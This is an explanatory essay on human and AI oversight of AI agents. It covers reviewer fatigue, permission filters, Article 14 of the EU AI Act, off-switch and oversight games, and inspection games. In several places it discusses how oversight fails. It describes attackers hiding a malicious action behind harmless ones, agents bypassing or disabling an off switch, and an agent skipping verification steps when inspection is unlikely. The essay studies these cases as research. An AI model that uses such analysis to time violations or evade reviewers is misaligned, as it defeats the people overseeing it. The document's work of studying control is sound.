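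Anthropic also used its model Claude to classify the likely reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the results only partly support this interpretation. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. We can tell from an interruption that someone was paying attention at that moment, but not how many mistakes the same person let pass.

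Some people respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Adding prompts may therefore reduce the amount of review.

### A day's worth of requests

Suppose an agent sends 200 requests a day, 2 of which are harmful, and a reviewer who handles all of them catches 50% of the harmful ones. The reviewer stops 1 harmful request a day on average. Now suppose a filter picks out 40 requests that contain 90% of the harmful ones, and the reviewer, with more time for each, catches 90% of the harmful requests in that group. The reviewer now stops an average of 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62 harmful requests a day.

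The reviewer catches more harmful requests when reading fewer requests overall, but only if both assumptions hold. The table shows how many harmful requests are stopped per day when the reviewer sees 40 requests.

| Share of harmful requests the filter selects | Reviewer catches 90% | Reviewer catches 70% | Reviewer catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.62 | 1.26 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 1.26 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
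| 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 20% (40 picked at random) | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

If the reviewer catches 90% of the harmful requests they see, the filter must select at least 56% of all harmful requests to match a review of all 200 requests. If a shorter queue doesn't make the reviewer more attentive, even a filter that selects 90% of the harmful requests leads to slightly fewer being caught than a full review, though it requires only a fifth as many reviews.

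Existing filters may be good enough. Anthropic tested a two-stage classifier for Claude Code on 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The fast first stage flagged 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the unauthorised ones. At those rates, the reviewer would see about 19 requests a day and, if they caught 90% of the harmful requests they saw, would stop 1.68 a day. Both stages together flagged only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of unauthorised ones, so the reviewer would see two or three requests a day and stop 1.49 harmful ones. Because the test included only 52 unauthorised actions, the full classifier's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, but even at 30% the reviewer would stop 1.26 harmful requests a day.

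In Yan's study, the model cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 and still sent all seven out-of-task actions to reviewers, but they blocked no more of those actions than when they reviewed all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts in a couple of minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so a similar cut could still help people who review 200 a day. But the result suggests that reducing the number of prompts won't help if people misunderstand what they are approving.

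Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect of longer review queues. The simulated reviewer makes no errors for the first 25 reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a floor of 20% reliability. On a deliberately difficult set of 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw the whole set, and 42% got through when the reviewer saw 64% of it. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and that assumption largely guarantees that some intermediate amount of review will do best.

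The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. When the filter sent 88% of routine actions for review, a malicious action that came after 50 harmless ones got through 40% of the time. When the filter sent 26%, the reviewer was still fresh and stopped it every time.

Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 200 tasks a day, that is 78 reviews against 59, so a company with limited review time should compare agents on how much review they need as well as on accuracy.

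### Test cases, breaks and second reviewers

A company can measure how well its reviewers catch harmful requests by planting known ones in the queue. Airports do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Adding eight harmful requests to the 200 daily requests would also raise the harmful share from 1% to nearly 5%, which should reduce misses if the low-prevalence effect carries over to permission requests.

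If the true detection rate is near 50%, the company needs about 96 planted cases to estimate it within 10 percentage points, which takes 12 days at eight cases a day. The cases must do no damage if a reviewer approves them, and they must resemble the agent's real faults, because a reviewer who learns to recognise crude fakes will score well and still miss the consent script. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes 25 planted errors, labelled easy, medium or hard to find, for a test of whether AI assistance helps people find errors in a research paper. With similar labels, a company could see which kinds of fault its reviewers miss.

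Breaks are a simple remedy for declining vigilance. Mackworth found that people who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests kept up their early performance, and European rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review. For permission prompts, limiting the number answered in one sitting may work better than limiting the minutes. Results from Anthropic's testers suggest that rotating reviewers before the fiftieth prompt would help, but would not be expected to raise performance above the 17% that people managed early on. Each new reviewer also has to learn the state of the task.

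A second reviewer helps to the extent that the two reviewers make different mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two of the eight weaknesses planted in a manuscript. Two such reviewers would together find 44% of the weaknesses if their errors were independent, but only 25% if they always missed the same ones. Reviewers should therefore decide without seeing each other's answers. A reviewer who knows a colleague has approved a request may treat that approval much as the students treated the flight aid.

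In the 40-request example, a second independent reviewer would raise the number of harmful requests stopped from 1.62 to 1.78. Almost all the harmful requests still missed would be ones the filter did not select. If the second person sampled the 160 requests that nobody reads, they would catch few harmful ones, but the sample would show whether the filter selects 90% of harmful requests.

### Help from a second AI system

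AI review is not subject to fatigue, and on some tasks it already outperforms people. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and this rate stayed flat as sessions got longer. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

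The experiment also shows that a person may add little to a good classifier. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those. If human and classifier errors had been independent, the testers would have stopped about 16, so presumably some commands looked less dangerous to both. The classifier and testers together would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

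Errors shared by the agent and its AI reviewer are a more serious risk. If both treat a blank consent field as a yes, the AI reviewer will approve the faulty script, and the person will see a reassuring message. Suppose a person working alone catches 50% of faults. With an AI reviewer, the person catches 95% of the faults it flags but only 20% of the others, because the person checks less carefully. If the AI reviewer flags 60% of faults, the pair catches 65%. If it flags 40%, the pair catches 50%, the same as the person alone. An AI reviewer that shares many of the agent's errors could easily flag fewer than 40%, and the pair would then catch fewer faults than the person alone.

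Using a different model for the assistant than for the agent should reduce the overlap in their mistakes, though models trained on similar data may still share some. The assistant should also receive the user's original instructions rather than the agent's version of them. Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands but withholds the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching unauthorised actions when it also received the agent's messages and the results of its commands.

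In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. The person who gave the instruction can judge what it covered better than any model, so it makes sense for the AI system to find the dangerous actions and ask that person whether the instruction covered them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* offers similar evidence from research review, where agents that reviewed 72 student projects reliably caught problems in code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context.

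### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and some regulated products. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. Providers must also supply the system in a way that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, a possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

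Awareness is a modest requirement, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions do not reliably prevent the bias. The article sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on how many decisions one person may review. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

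The duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants will generally fall under the duty from December 2027, while one that only moves customer records between databases probably won't fall under it.

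## Games in which the agent decides whether to ask

A software gate stops an agent whether or not the agent sees a need to stop. Between gates, the agent decides when to consult a person. Asking helps only if the reviewer responds usefully, and the reviewer can respond well only by working out what the request reveals. Game theory can represent this mutual dependence. The games below assume that the agent and the reviewer want the same or nearly the same result, so they don't cover agents that would evade review.

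### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the simplest version of the problem. An agent considering one action can take it at once, drop it, or propose it and wait for a person, who either allows it or switches the agent off. Acting at once represents any way of bypassing oversight, including disabling the off switch. The agent wants whatever is best for the person but does not know how much the person values the action.

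Suppose an agent is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and dropping the action is worth 0. If the agent waits for a reviewer who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the reviewer never errs, waiting is never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be good or bad. This is because the reviewer's answer gives the agent information about the action's value without any loss, and such information cannot make a rational decision worse.

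Now suppose the reviewer makes the wrong call with probability x. Good actions contribute 6(1 − x) and bad ones −4x, so waiting is worth 6 − 10x. This falls to 2 when x is 0.4, and if the reviewer errs more often than that, the agent does better to act alone. A more confident agent tolerates less error:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of waiting for a perfect reviewer | Error rate above which the agent should act alone |
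|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

An agent that is certain of an action's value should wait for review only if the reviewer is perfect. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

### Reviewer errors and the price of a request

The single error rate x combines two kinds of mistake. If the reviewer approves a share m of bad actions and rejects a share f of good ones, waiting beats acting alone by 4(1 − m) − 6f. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. With a reviewer who did the same but never rejected a good action, waiting would still beat acting alone by about 0.54. Careless approval makes review nearly worthless, but it gives a cooperative agent no reason to bypass the reviewer unless asking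 has some drawback of its own.

If asking carries a penalty, the agent should ask only when the harm it expects the reviewer to prevent exceeds that penalty, which is the same test applied earlier to gates. Requests also tire the reviewer, as Turan stresses, so an agent that assigns every request the same low penalty will ask too often.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more detailed model of error, in which the reviewer approves an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). A larger β means a less reliable reviewer. At β = 5, the reviewer is wrong about 12% of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, and 40% of the time when it is worth +2 or −2. The model fits reviewers who examine deletions more closely than file reads, but it does not account for people who approve an obviously dangerous command because it arrives after 50 harmless ones.

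If the agent's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

σ² × (average responsiveness of the reviewer) − |μ| × (chance that the reviewer overrides the agent's best guess)

Responsiveness is the rate at which the probability of approval rises with the action's value. The second term is what the agent would lose if overrides came at random. The agent therefore does better by waiting when it is uncertain about an action's value and the reviewer is more likely to approve actions of higher value.

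In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, agents created the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made them defer more and achieve less, especially when they had many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance. An overconfident agent resists correction by a person it considers irrational, while an underconfident one asks too often to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds, under several models of limited rationality, that an agent leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

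The original game covers a single decision, and the reviewer is the agent's only source of information about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself. A coding agent that can read old emails and company policies has many such sources. The game also describes what an agent should do given its beliefs. A language model has no explicit probability distribution over its user's wishes, so a company would have to test whether the model asks more often when an instruction is less clear.

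### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the choice to tasks with many steps. At each step, an agent that gets no further training proposes an action. A control layer on top of the agent then chooses to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*, and at the same time the reviewer chooses to *trust* or *oversee*.

| | Reviewer trusts | Reviewer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
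| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The reviewer can keep it, replace it or shut the agent down |

In the Oversight Game, the reviewer cannot override an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical, and to isolate what would lead an agent to ask voluntarily. In the migration, a software gate before step 35 would hold back the email whatever the agent chose, so the game describes the steps without a gate. It reduces to the off-switch game when there is one step, the reviewer always oversees, and the only options are approval and shutdown.

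The main theorem concerns potential games. In such a game, a single function Φ, the potential, records every gain or loss that either party can bring about by changing its own policy. If the agent raises its own value by 3 by playing instead of asking, Φ also rises by 3. Each party's value then splits into two parts:

Agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the reviewer's policy

Reviewer's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's policy

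The theorem also needs the ask-burden assumption, which is that the reviewer's second term does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing at some step. Intuitively, people do not benefit from the interruption itself.

Under these two conditions, if the agent does at least as well by playing as by asking at some step, the reviewer also does at least as well when the agent plays. When the agent switches from asking to playing, the reviewer's policy does not change, so the agent's second term stays the same and any gain for the agent must be a gain in Φ. The reviewer's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in the reviewer's second term. Neither change is negative, so the switch cannot make the reviewer worse off.

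### How much the guarantee assumes

The proof is sound, but it relies mostly on the ask-burden assumption. The second term in the reviewer's value contains whatever the reviewer cares about that the agent's value leaves out. Suppose an agent skips a question and gains 3 by finishing sooner. The reviewer also gains 3 from the speed but loses 8 through harm that the agent does not count, so the reviewer's value falls by 5. This can still be a potential game, but the second term has fallen by 8, which violates the assumption. The theorem therefore does not apply to this kind of agent, which is the kind a company would most want protection from.

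Overman and Bayati offer two ways to meet the conditions. One is to give both parties the same reward, which makes both second terms zero. The theorem is then trivial, because anything that raises one party's reward raises the other's identical reward. The other is a protocol in which the reviewer can correct the agent only by shutting it down. This protocol rules out, by assumption, an agent that values the proposed action more than the reviewer does.

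The shared reward at each step is

−λ if the executed action is unsafe, −c_ask if the agent asks, −c_over if the reviewer oversees

Designers need a list of the unsafe actions in every situation, though they do not need to know what reward the agent originally learned from. For the migration, someone would have to specify, before the agent ran into the problem, that it is unsafe to email customers who left the consent question blank.

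A second theorem states that there is a safe equilibrium with as little oversight as possible. Much of this holds by definition, because the equilibrium is chosen as the pair of policies with the least oversight among all pairs that never lead to an unsafe action. The theorem also states that neither party can reduce oversight further by changing only its own policy while keeping the pair safe, which follows because no safe pair has less oversight. The theorem does not show that learning will find this pair.

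Overman and Bayati also calculate how large the penalty λ must be for the best pair of policies to be safe:

λ > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)η)

Here γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight, and η is the lowest chance of a violation under any unsafe pair. With costs of 0.1 each and γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 20/η. The first experiment's penalty of 50 is enough only if every unsafe pair has more than a 40% chance of causing a violation. An agent that asks 99.9% of the time at one risky step has a far smaller chance of causing one. The proof also counts every violation at the full penalty, although the game discounts later ones, so that a penalty of 50 at step 20 counts as about 41.

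A weaker guarantee applies when the parties' rewards differ slightly. If each party's reward stays within κ of a shared one at every step, the reviewer can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent switches to playing. For κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 200, which is four times the penalty for a violation and too loose to be reassuring.

### Two experiments with trained players

The first experiment used a simulated grid of 10 by 12 squares. Overman and Bayati trained an agent to reach a goal along efficient paths, then put lava across those paths in three places without retraining it. On its own, the agent walked through all three. They then trained the agent's control layer and a simulated reviewer with the shared reward. The reviewer could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, so its correction was a random safe move.

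The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and intervention settled at 28.2% of steps. The 15% is easy to improve on, because it comes from two untrained players who each intervened about half the time. Overman and Bayati also tried unequal penalties, with the penalty for overseeing ten times that for asking. Violations again fell to zero, but the agent asked at about 40% of steps and the reviewer oversaw only about 32%, so the reviewer ignored a request at no fewer than 8% of steps.

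The second experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a collection of tasks in which an assistant that can use email, payments or other tools receives incomplete instructions. In one scenario, a host asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock from 8 p.m., and the assistant has to work out who was invited and when the access should end. Overman and Bayati had Claude Opus 4.5 turn each scenario into a chain of roughly ten situations, with at most two or three risky decisions. Asking and overseeing each carried a 3-point penalty.

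In the smart-lock scenario, an agent that always acts alone scores −32 points on average, and one that asks at every step scores −18. The paper gives +21 for asking only at the two risky steps, but that figure omits half of the oversight costs and the 30% chance that the first check ends the task. Including both gives +11 to +13, still easily the best of the three.

Two copies of the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model played the agent and the reviewer, and each learned separately on 114 scenarios. On the other 30 scenarios, averaged over ten training runs, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones (an appendix table gives 99.2% for risky steps). The reviewer model oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

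The experiment gave the models considerable help. Their instructions were to ask or oversee when a task was ambiguous or an action risky, and both already did so at about 85% of risky steps before training. At the second risky step of the smart-lock task, the description of the situation included the fact that the user had given no end time, an omission that a working agent would have to notice itself. Asking and overseeing together also always led to a safe outcome, which human reviewers do not achieve.

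The larger improvement was at the safe steps, where both rates fell from 40–50% to below 10%. The experiment is good evidence that training can remove unnecessary requests when the risks are visible, but much weaker evidence that an agent will recognise a hidden risk or that a person will respond well to its request.

### Learning the wrong habit

In a potential game, parties that each improve their own policy will approach an equilibrium, but it may be a bad one. Suppose an action has an expected harm of 5, asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each, and overseeing a request prevents all the harm. The shared rewards are:

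| | Reviewer trusts | Reviewer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −5 | −5.1 |
| Agent asks | −5.1 | −0.2 |

Ask-oversee is clearly best, and neither party gains by switching away from it alone. But play-trust is also stable, because the team loses 0.1 if only one party switches. If the agent starts asking while the reviewer still trusts, the request changes nothing. If the reviewer starts overseeing while the agent still plays, the reviewer's attention cannot stop the action.

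The equilibrium the parties learn depends on how often the agent asks and the reviewer oversees at the start. If the reviewer oversees with probability h, asking prevents an expected 5h of harm but carries a penalty of 0.1, so the agent gains from asking only when h exceeds 2%. Likewise, the reviewer gains from overseeing only if the agent asks more than 2% of the time. If both start below 2%, they learn to ask and oversee even less often.

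Two per cent is a low threshold, and the players in both experiments started far above it. The threshold rises if reviewers prevent less harm. If overseeing prevented only 13.6% of the harm, matching the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, asking would be worthwhile only if the reviewer oversaw at least about 15% of requests.

The trap also depends on the two parties choosing at the same moment. If the reviewer decides after seeing the request, overseeing lowers the reviewer's payoff by 0.1 but avoids a loss of 5, so a sensible reviewer oversees and the agent can count on it. Most approval prompts follow this order. The trap remains when people approve prompts out of habit, because their answer is effectively fixed before the request arrives. A company can reduce the danger by starting with compulsory gates and removing them only after reviewers have shown that they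 act on requests.

### When each side has private information

The off-switch game assumes that the user knows everything the agent knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption and find that even a cooperative agent with a perfectly rational user should sometimes act without asking.

In the paper's example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

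| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks but cannot tell the user which code it has. A user on version 1.0 expects −1 on average and refuses, while a user on version 2.0 expects +2 and approves. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The agent does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Users on version 1.0 then get the +3 they would have refused, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

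If the agent can say which code it has, the user approves only the two good combinations and the average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The agent can then ask every time without losing anything. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. This is a strong reason to put the agent's findings in the request, instead of asking only for a yes or no.

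Garber and colleagues show that giving the user more information, or the agent less, can make the agent ask less often. In the file example, if the user does not know the version, the agent can ask every time and the user can approve everything, for an average of 0.5, which is as much as the agent can get by acting alone. Once the user learns the version, the best plan averages 1.75, but it requires the agent to run legacy code without asking. Limited communication can also reduce deference, although neither extra information nor extra communication ever lowers the best average result.

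A company should therefore not judge oversight by the number of requests, since the uninformed user receives every request and contributes nothing. However, Garber and colleagues assume free requests, a single decision and a rational user. A company that doubts its agent's judgement may prefer an agent that always waits, even if this loses 0.75 in the example. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes that approach by giving the agent several separate utilities, including one that protects the off switch. Overman and Bayati note that the resulting guarantee does not require the agent to be uncertain about what people want.

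### Requests as credible warnings

An agent that knows of a danger may also stay silent because it expects the reviewer to ignore it. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the agent private knowledge of an action's quality and the reviewer private knowledge of what matters. (A contextual bandit is a decision problem in which each choice brings a reward but does not change the next situation.)

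In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to quickly retrieve an item from a high shelf. Its sensors can detect that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, but the floor operator cannot see this.

| Outcome | Value to the operator | Chance if the shelf is sound | Chance if the bracket is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval is 30% faster | +500 | 80% | 0% |
| Faster, but slightly misaligned | +200 | 15% | 0% |
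| Normal retrieval | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Item drops | −700 | 0% | 20% |
| Stack topples | −1,000 | 0% | 70% |
| Average | | +430 | −840 |

The operator believes there is a 30% chance that the bracket is failing, so she expects the retrieval to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. She would trust the robot even if it asked. Asking would lower the payoff by 100, and the robot expects it to change nothing, so it goes ahead without asking. If the bracket is failing, the average loss is 840, even though the robot knew of the danger and both sides wanted to avoid it.

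If both sides understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is failing, the operator can infer from a request that the retrieval is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot still doesn't know her priorities and gives a 50% chance that she is the kind of operator who would want to stop. A request therefore prevents an average loss of 0.5 × 840 = 420, or 320 after subtracting the 100 lost by asking. The bracket is failing 30% of the time, so the arrangement is worth 0.3 × 320 = 96 per proposed retrieval.

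Asking is worthwhile under this arrangement whenever the chance that the operator would want to stop exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. The rarity of the hazard does not affect that threshold, because the operator learns of the hazard from the request. If she treats a request as uninformative, she will intervene only if she already puts the chance of a failing bracket above 430/1,270, or about 34%, and below that level the robot's knowledge has no effect on her decision.

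The penalty for making a request affects the robot's decision in both cases. If the penalty rose above 420, the robot would stay silent even with an operator who understood its warnings. A company that trains an agent to avoid interrupting people could therefore miss warnings it would have wanted.

Requests also become less informative if the agent makes too many. At a 30% hazard rate, the robot could ask before as many as 83% of safe retrievals and a request would still raise the operator's estimate of the risk above 34%. If only 1% of retrievals were hazardous, it could ask before fewer than 2% of the safe ones. The Qwen3 agent asks at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. If a fifth of all steps were dangerous, about 86% of its requests would come at dangerous steps, well above the 34% threshold. If 1% were dangerous, only about 20% of its requests would come at dangerous steps,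 and Tong's operator would approve them without checking.

When a request includes evidence, the reviewer can rely less on the agent's track record to judge it. A photograph of the bent bracket would persuade the operator even if the robot had raised several false alarms. In the migration, the reviewer learns very little from "May I send the email?" but can check the claim that "10,000 customers left the consent question blank, and the script counts them as willing."

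Routine permission prompts cause the same loss of meaning, since a prompt required by a rule gives reviewers little information about whether the agent has found a problem. If the agent's own warnings appear on the same screen, reviewers will probably treat them the same way. Warnings should therefore look different from routine prompts, and the company should record how often the warnings are right.

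Tong's results are mathematical, and no experiment has yet tested whether people read requests this way. But the situation is common. In another of Tong's examples, a chief executive with no technical background supervises a coding agent. The agent finds that a proposed change to the login system will expose a hidden timing fault, which the executive cannot see.

### Learning from outcomes and from requests

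An operator who at first ignores the meaning of requests may still learn from experience. In the warehouse, one hazardous retrieval takes her past the 34% threshold whatever its outcome, but learning this way costs an average of 840. A dropped item or toppled stack proves that the bracket is failing. Even a normal retrieval is twice as likely with a failing bracket as with a sound one, so it raises her estimated probability of a failing bracket from 30% to 46%.

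The reviewer learns more slowly when outcomes are less clear. Tong proves that the expected number of harmful actions before the reviewer begins to intervene is between L/η and (L + M)/η. L is the distance from the reviewer's starting belief to the threshold for intervening, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p). η is the average evidence from one outcome, and M is the most evidence that one outcome can add.

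Suppose the executive initially sees a 5% chance that the agent's changes are faulty and would intervene if that rose to 34%. Users complain after 20% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones. L is then about 2.27, η about 0.044 and M about 0.69, so the executive can expect to approve between 51 and 67 faulty changes before intervening. Better measurements after each change would shorten the delay, but an agent that already knows of the fault could end the delay much sooner.

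Tong also considers an agent that asks whenever it knows of a hazard. In this version, the reviewer takes each request into account only from the next round on. The first harmful action therefore goes ahead, but a reviewer who cares about the harm stops the action in later rounds. If γ is the weight on next round's results relative to this round's, this policy beats never asking when the chance of having such a reviewer exceeds the one-round threshold divided by γ. In the warehouse, with γ = 0.9, the threshold rises from about 12% to 13%.

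This comparison shows only that asking can be better than never asking. Tong does not find the best mixture of asking and waiting for outcomes. Under the policy in the proof, the agent keeps making requests that lower the payoff, even when the reviewer does not want to stop the action. A reviewer who considers the request before answering also avoids the first loss.

Both kinds of learning also require the hidden condition to last. In Tong's game, the quality of the robot's proposals stays the same from round to round, so what the operator learns from one retrieval applies to the next. But the migration sends its email only once. If the reviewer learns to take the agent's warnings seriously only from complaints, 10,000 people will already have received a message they never agreed to. The reviewer therefore has to understand the warning when it first appears.

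## Inspecting an agent that may not do what is wanted

In the games about asking for review, the agent and the reviewer want nearly the same result. If the migration agent's training instead rewarded it for finishing early, it would gain by skipping the comparison of old and new records at steps 36–38. It would then have no reason to ask for review, and the company would have to find the violation itself.

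### The inspection game

Suppose skipping the comparison is worth 1 to the agent if nobody notices and −9 if the company catches it. An inspection costs the company 2 and always reveals a violation in time to prevent a loss of 100. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

| Payoffs (agent, company) | Company inspects | Company does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
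| Agent violates | −9, −2 | 1, −100 |

If the company inspects with probability p, a violation is worth (1 − p) − 9p = 1 − 10p to the agent, on average. Complying is worth 0, so the two are equal when p is 10%. If the agent violates with probability v, the company loses an average of 100v by not inspecting and 2 by inspecting, and these are equal when v is 2%. So in the only equilibrium, the company inspects 10% of migrations and the agent violates in 2%.

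The company loses an average of 2 per migration, which is no better than inspecting every one. It also misses 90% of the violations.

A harsher penalty does not reduce violations. If the agent loses 99 when the company catches it, a violation is worth 1 − 100p. The company then inspects less until the agent is again willing to take the risk, which puts the equilibrium inspection rate at 1%. The violation rate stays at 2% because it depends only on the company's inspection cost of 2 and its loss of 100. With fewer inspections, undetected violations rise slightly, from 1.8% of migrations to 1.98%. Cheaper inspections would reduce violations, to 1% of migrations if an inspection cost 1.

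### Committing to inspect

The result changes if the company can commit to an inspection rate slightly above 10%. At 11%, a violation is worth 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 to the agent, so it complies. The company then spends an average of 0.22 per migration instead of losing 2. A harsher penalty is now useful, because with a penalty of 99 any rate above 1% is enough to deter violations.

A commitment to inspect is hard to keep, because a manager who cancels the inspections saves 0.22 per migration and sees no harm until the agent's behaviour changes.

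The inspection rate must also be higher if inspectors miss violations. An inspector who notices half of them has to inspect more than 20% of migrations. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and an inspector who notices that share of violations has to inspect about 74% of migrations. If inspectors notice fewer than 10%, even inspecting every migration will not deter the agent.

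Some regulators have found ways to commit themselves to carrying out inspections. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) gives the example of German banking supervision, where the European Central Bank or the supervisory agency BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank carries them out. The body that decides on an audit doesn't pay for it, so it has no reason to skip one. The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes its inspections, which covered more than 44,000 facilities in the year to April 2021, so outsiders can see whether it is still inspecting at the same rate.

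A company could copy both arrangements. One team would set the rate, software would draw the sample, another team would do the inspections, and the company would publish the monthly count. Achim and Knoepfle warn that hiring a contractor to run the whole process would not solve the problem, because the contractor would be tempted to skip inspections.

Inspection can also be combined with a reward. *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) describes a principal (the party who delegates the work) who promises to pay for success but withholds payment if an inspection shows that the agent did not take the agreed action. In the paper's example, success is worth 1 to the principal. Careful work always succeeds and costs the agent 0.35, careless work succeeds half the time and costs 0.10, and doing nothing succeeds 10% of the time. Inspecting for careful work costs 0.10.

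Without inspections, the principal has to pay 0.50 to get careful work and keeps 0.50. With an inspection every time, a payment of 0.35 is enough, and the principal keeps 0.55. The paper reports that the principal keeps 0.607 by inspecting three times in seven at the same payment, but it does not account for the agent then earning more by doing nothing (0.02 on average) than by working carefully (0). Paying 0.375 and inspecting one time in three removes that incentive. The principal then keeps about 0.592, so random inspection is still the best of the three options.

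### Random or periodic inspection

An inspector who can commit still has to decide when to inspect. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a firm that profits from its reputation for quality. The firm's private effort makes high quality more likely, and each inspection reveals the current quality to the public. The inspector imposes no fines. Quality changes slowly, so an inspection next month still reveals something about effort today.

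The firm makes full effort if, at every moment, the next inspection is close enough:

average of e^(−(r+λ)T) ≥ q

Here T is the time until the next inspection, r is the firm's discount rate, λ is the rate at which quality can change, and q rises with the cost of effort. If r + λ is 10% per week and q is 0.5, periodic inspections can be at most ln(2)/0.1 = 6.9 weeks apart. Random inspections with a constant hazard rate, which are equally likely at every moment no matter how long ago the last one was, need a rate of only 10% per week, or one every ten weeks on average.

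Random inspections save effort compared with a fixed schedule. Under a fixed schedule, the firm has the least reason to work just after an inspection, so inspections must be frequent enough to motivate it then, which is more frequent than the rest of the interval requires. Random inspections with a constant hazard rate are equally likely at every moment, however recent the last one was, and so keep the incentive at the required level throughout.

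Periodic reviews are better when the inspector mainly wants information. Quality rarely changes within a day of an inspection, so a second one that soon would reveal little. It is better to wait until the inspector is uncertain again.

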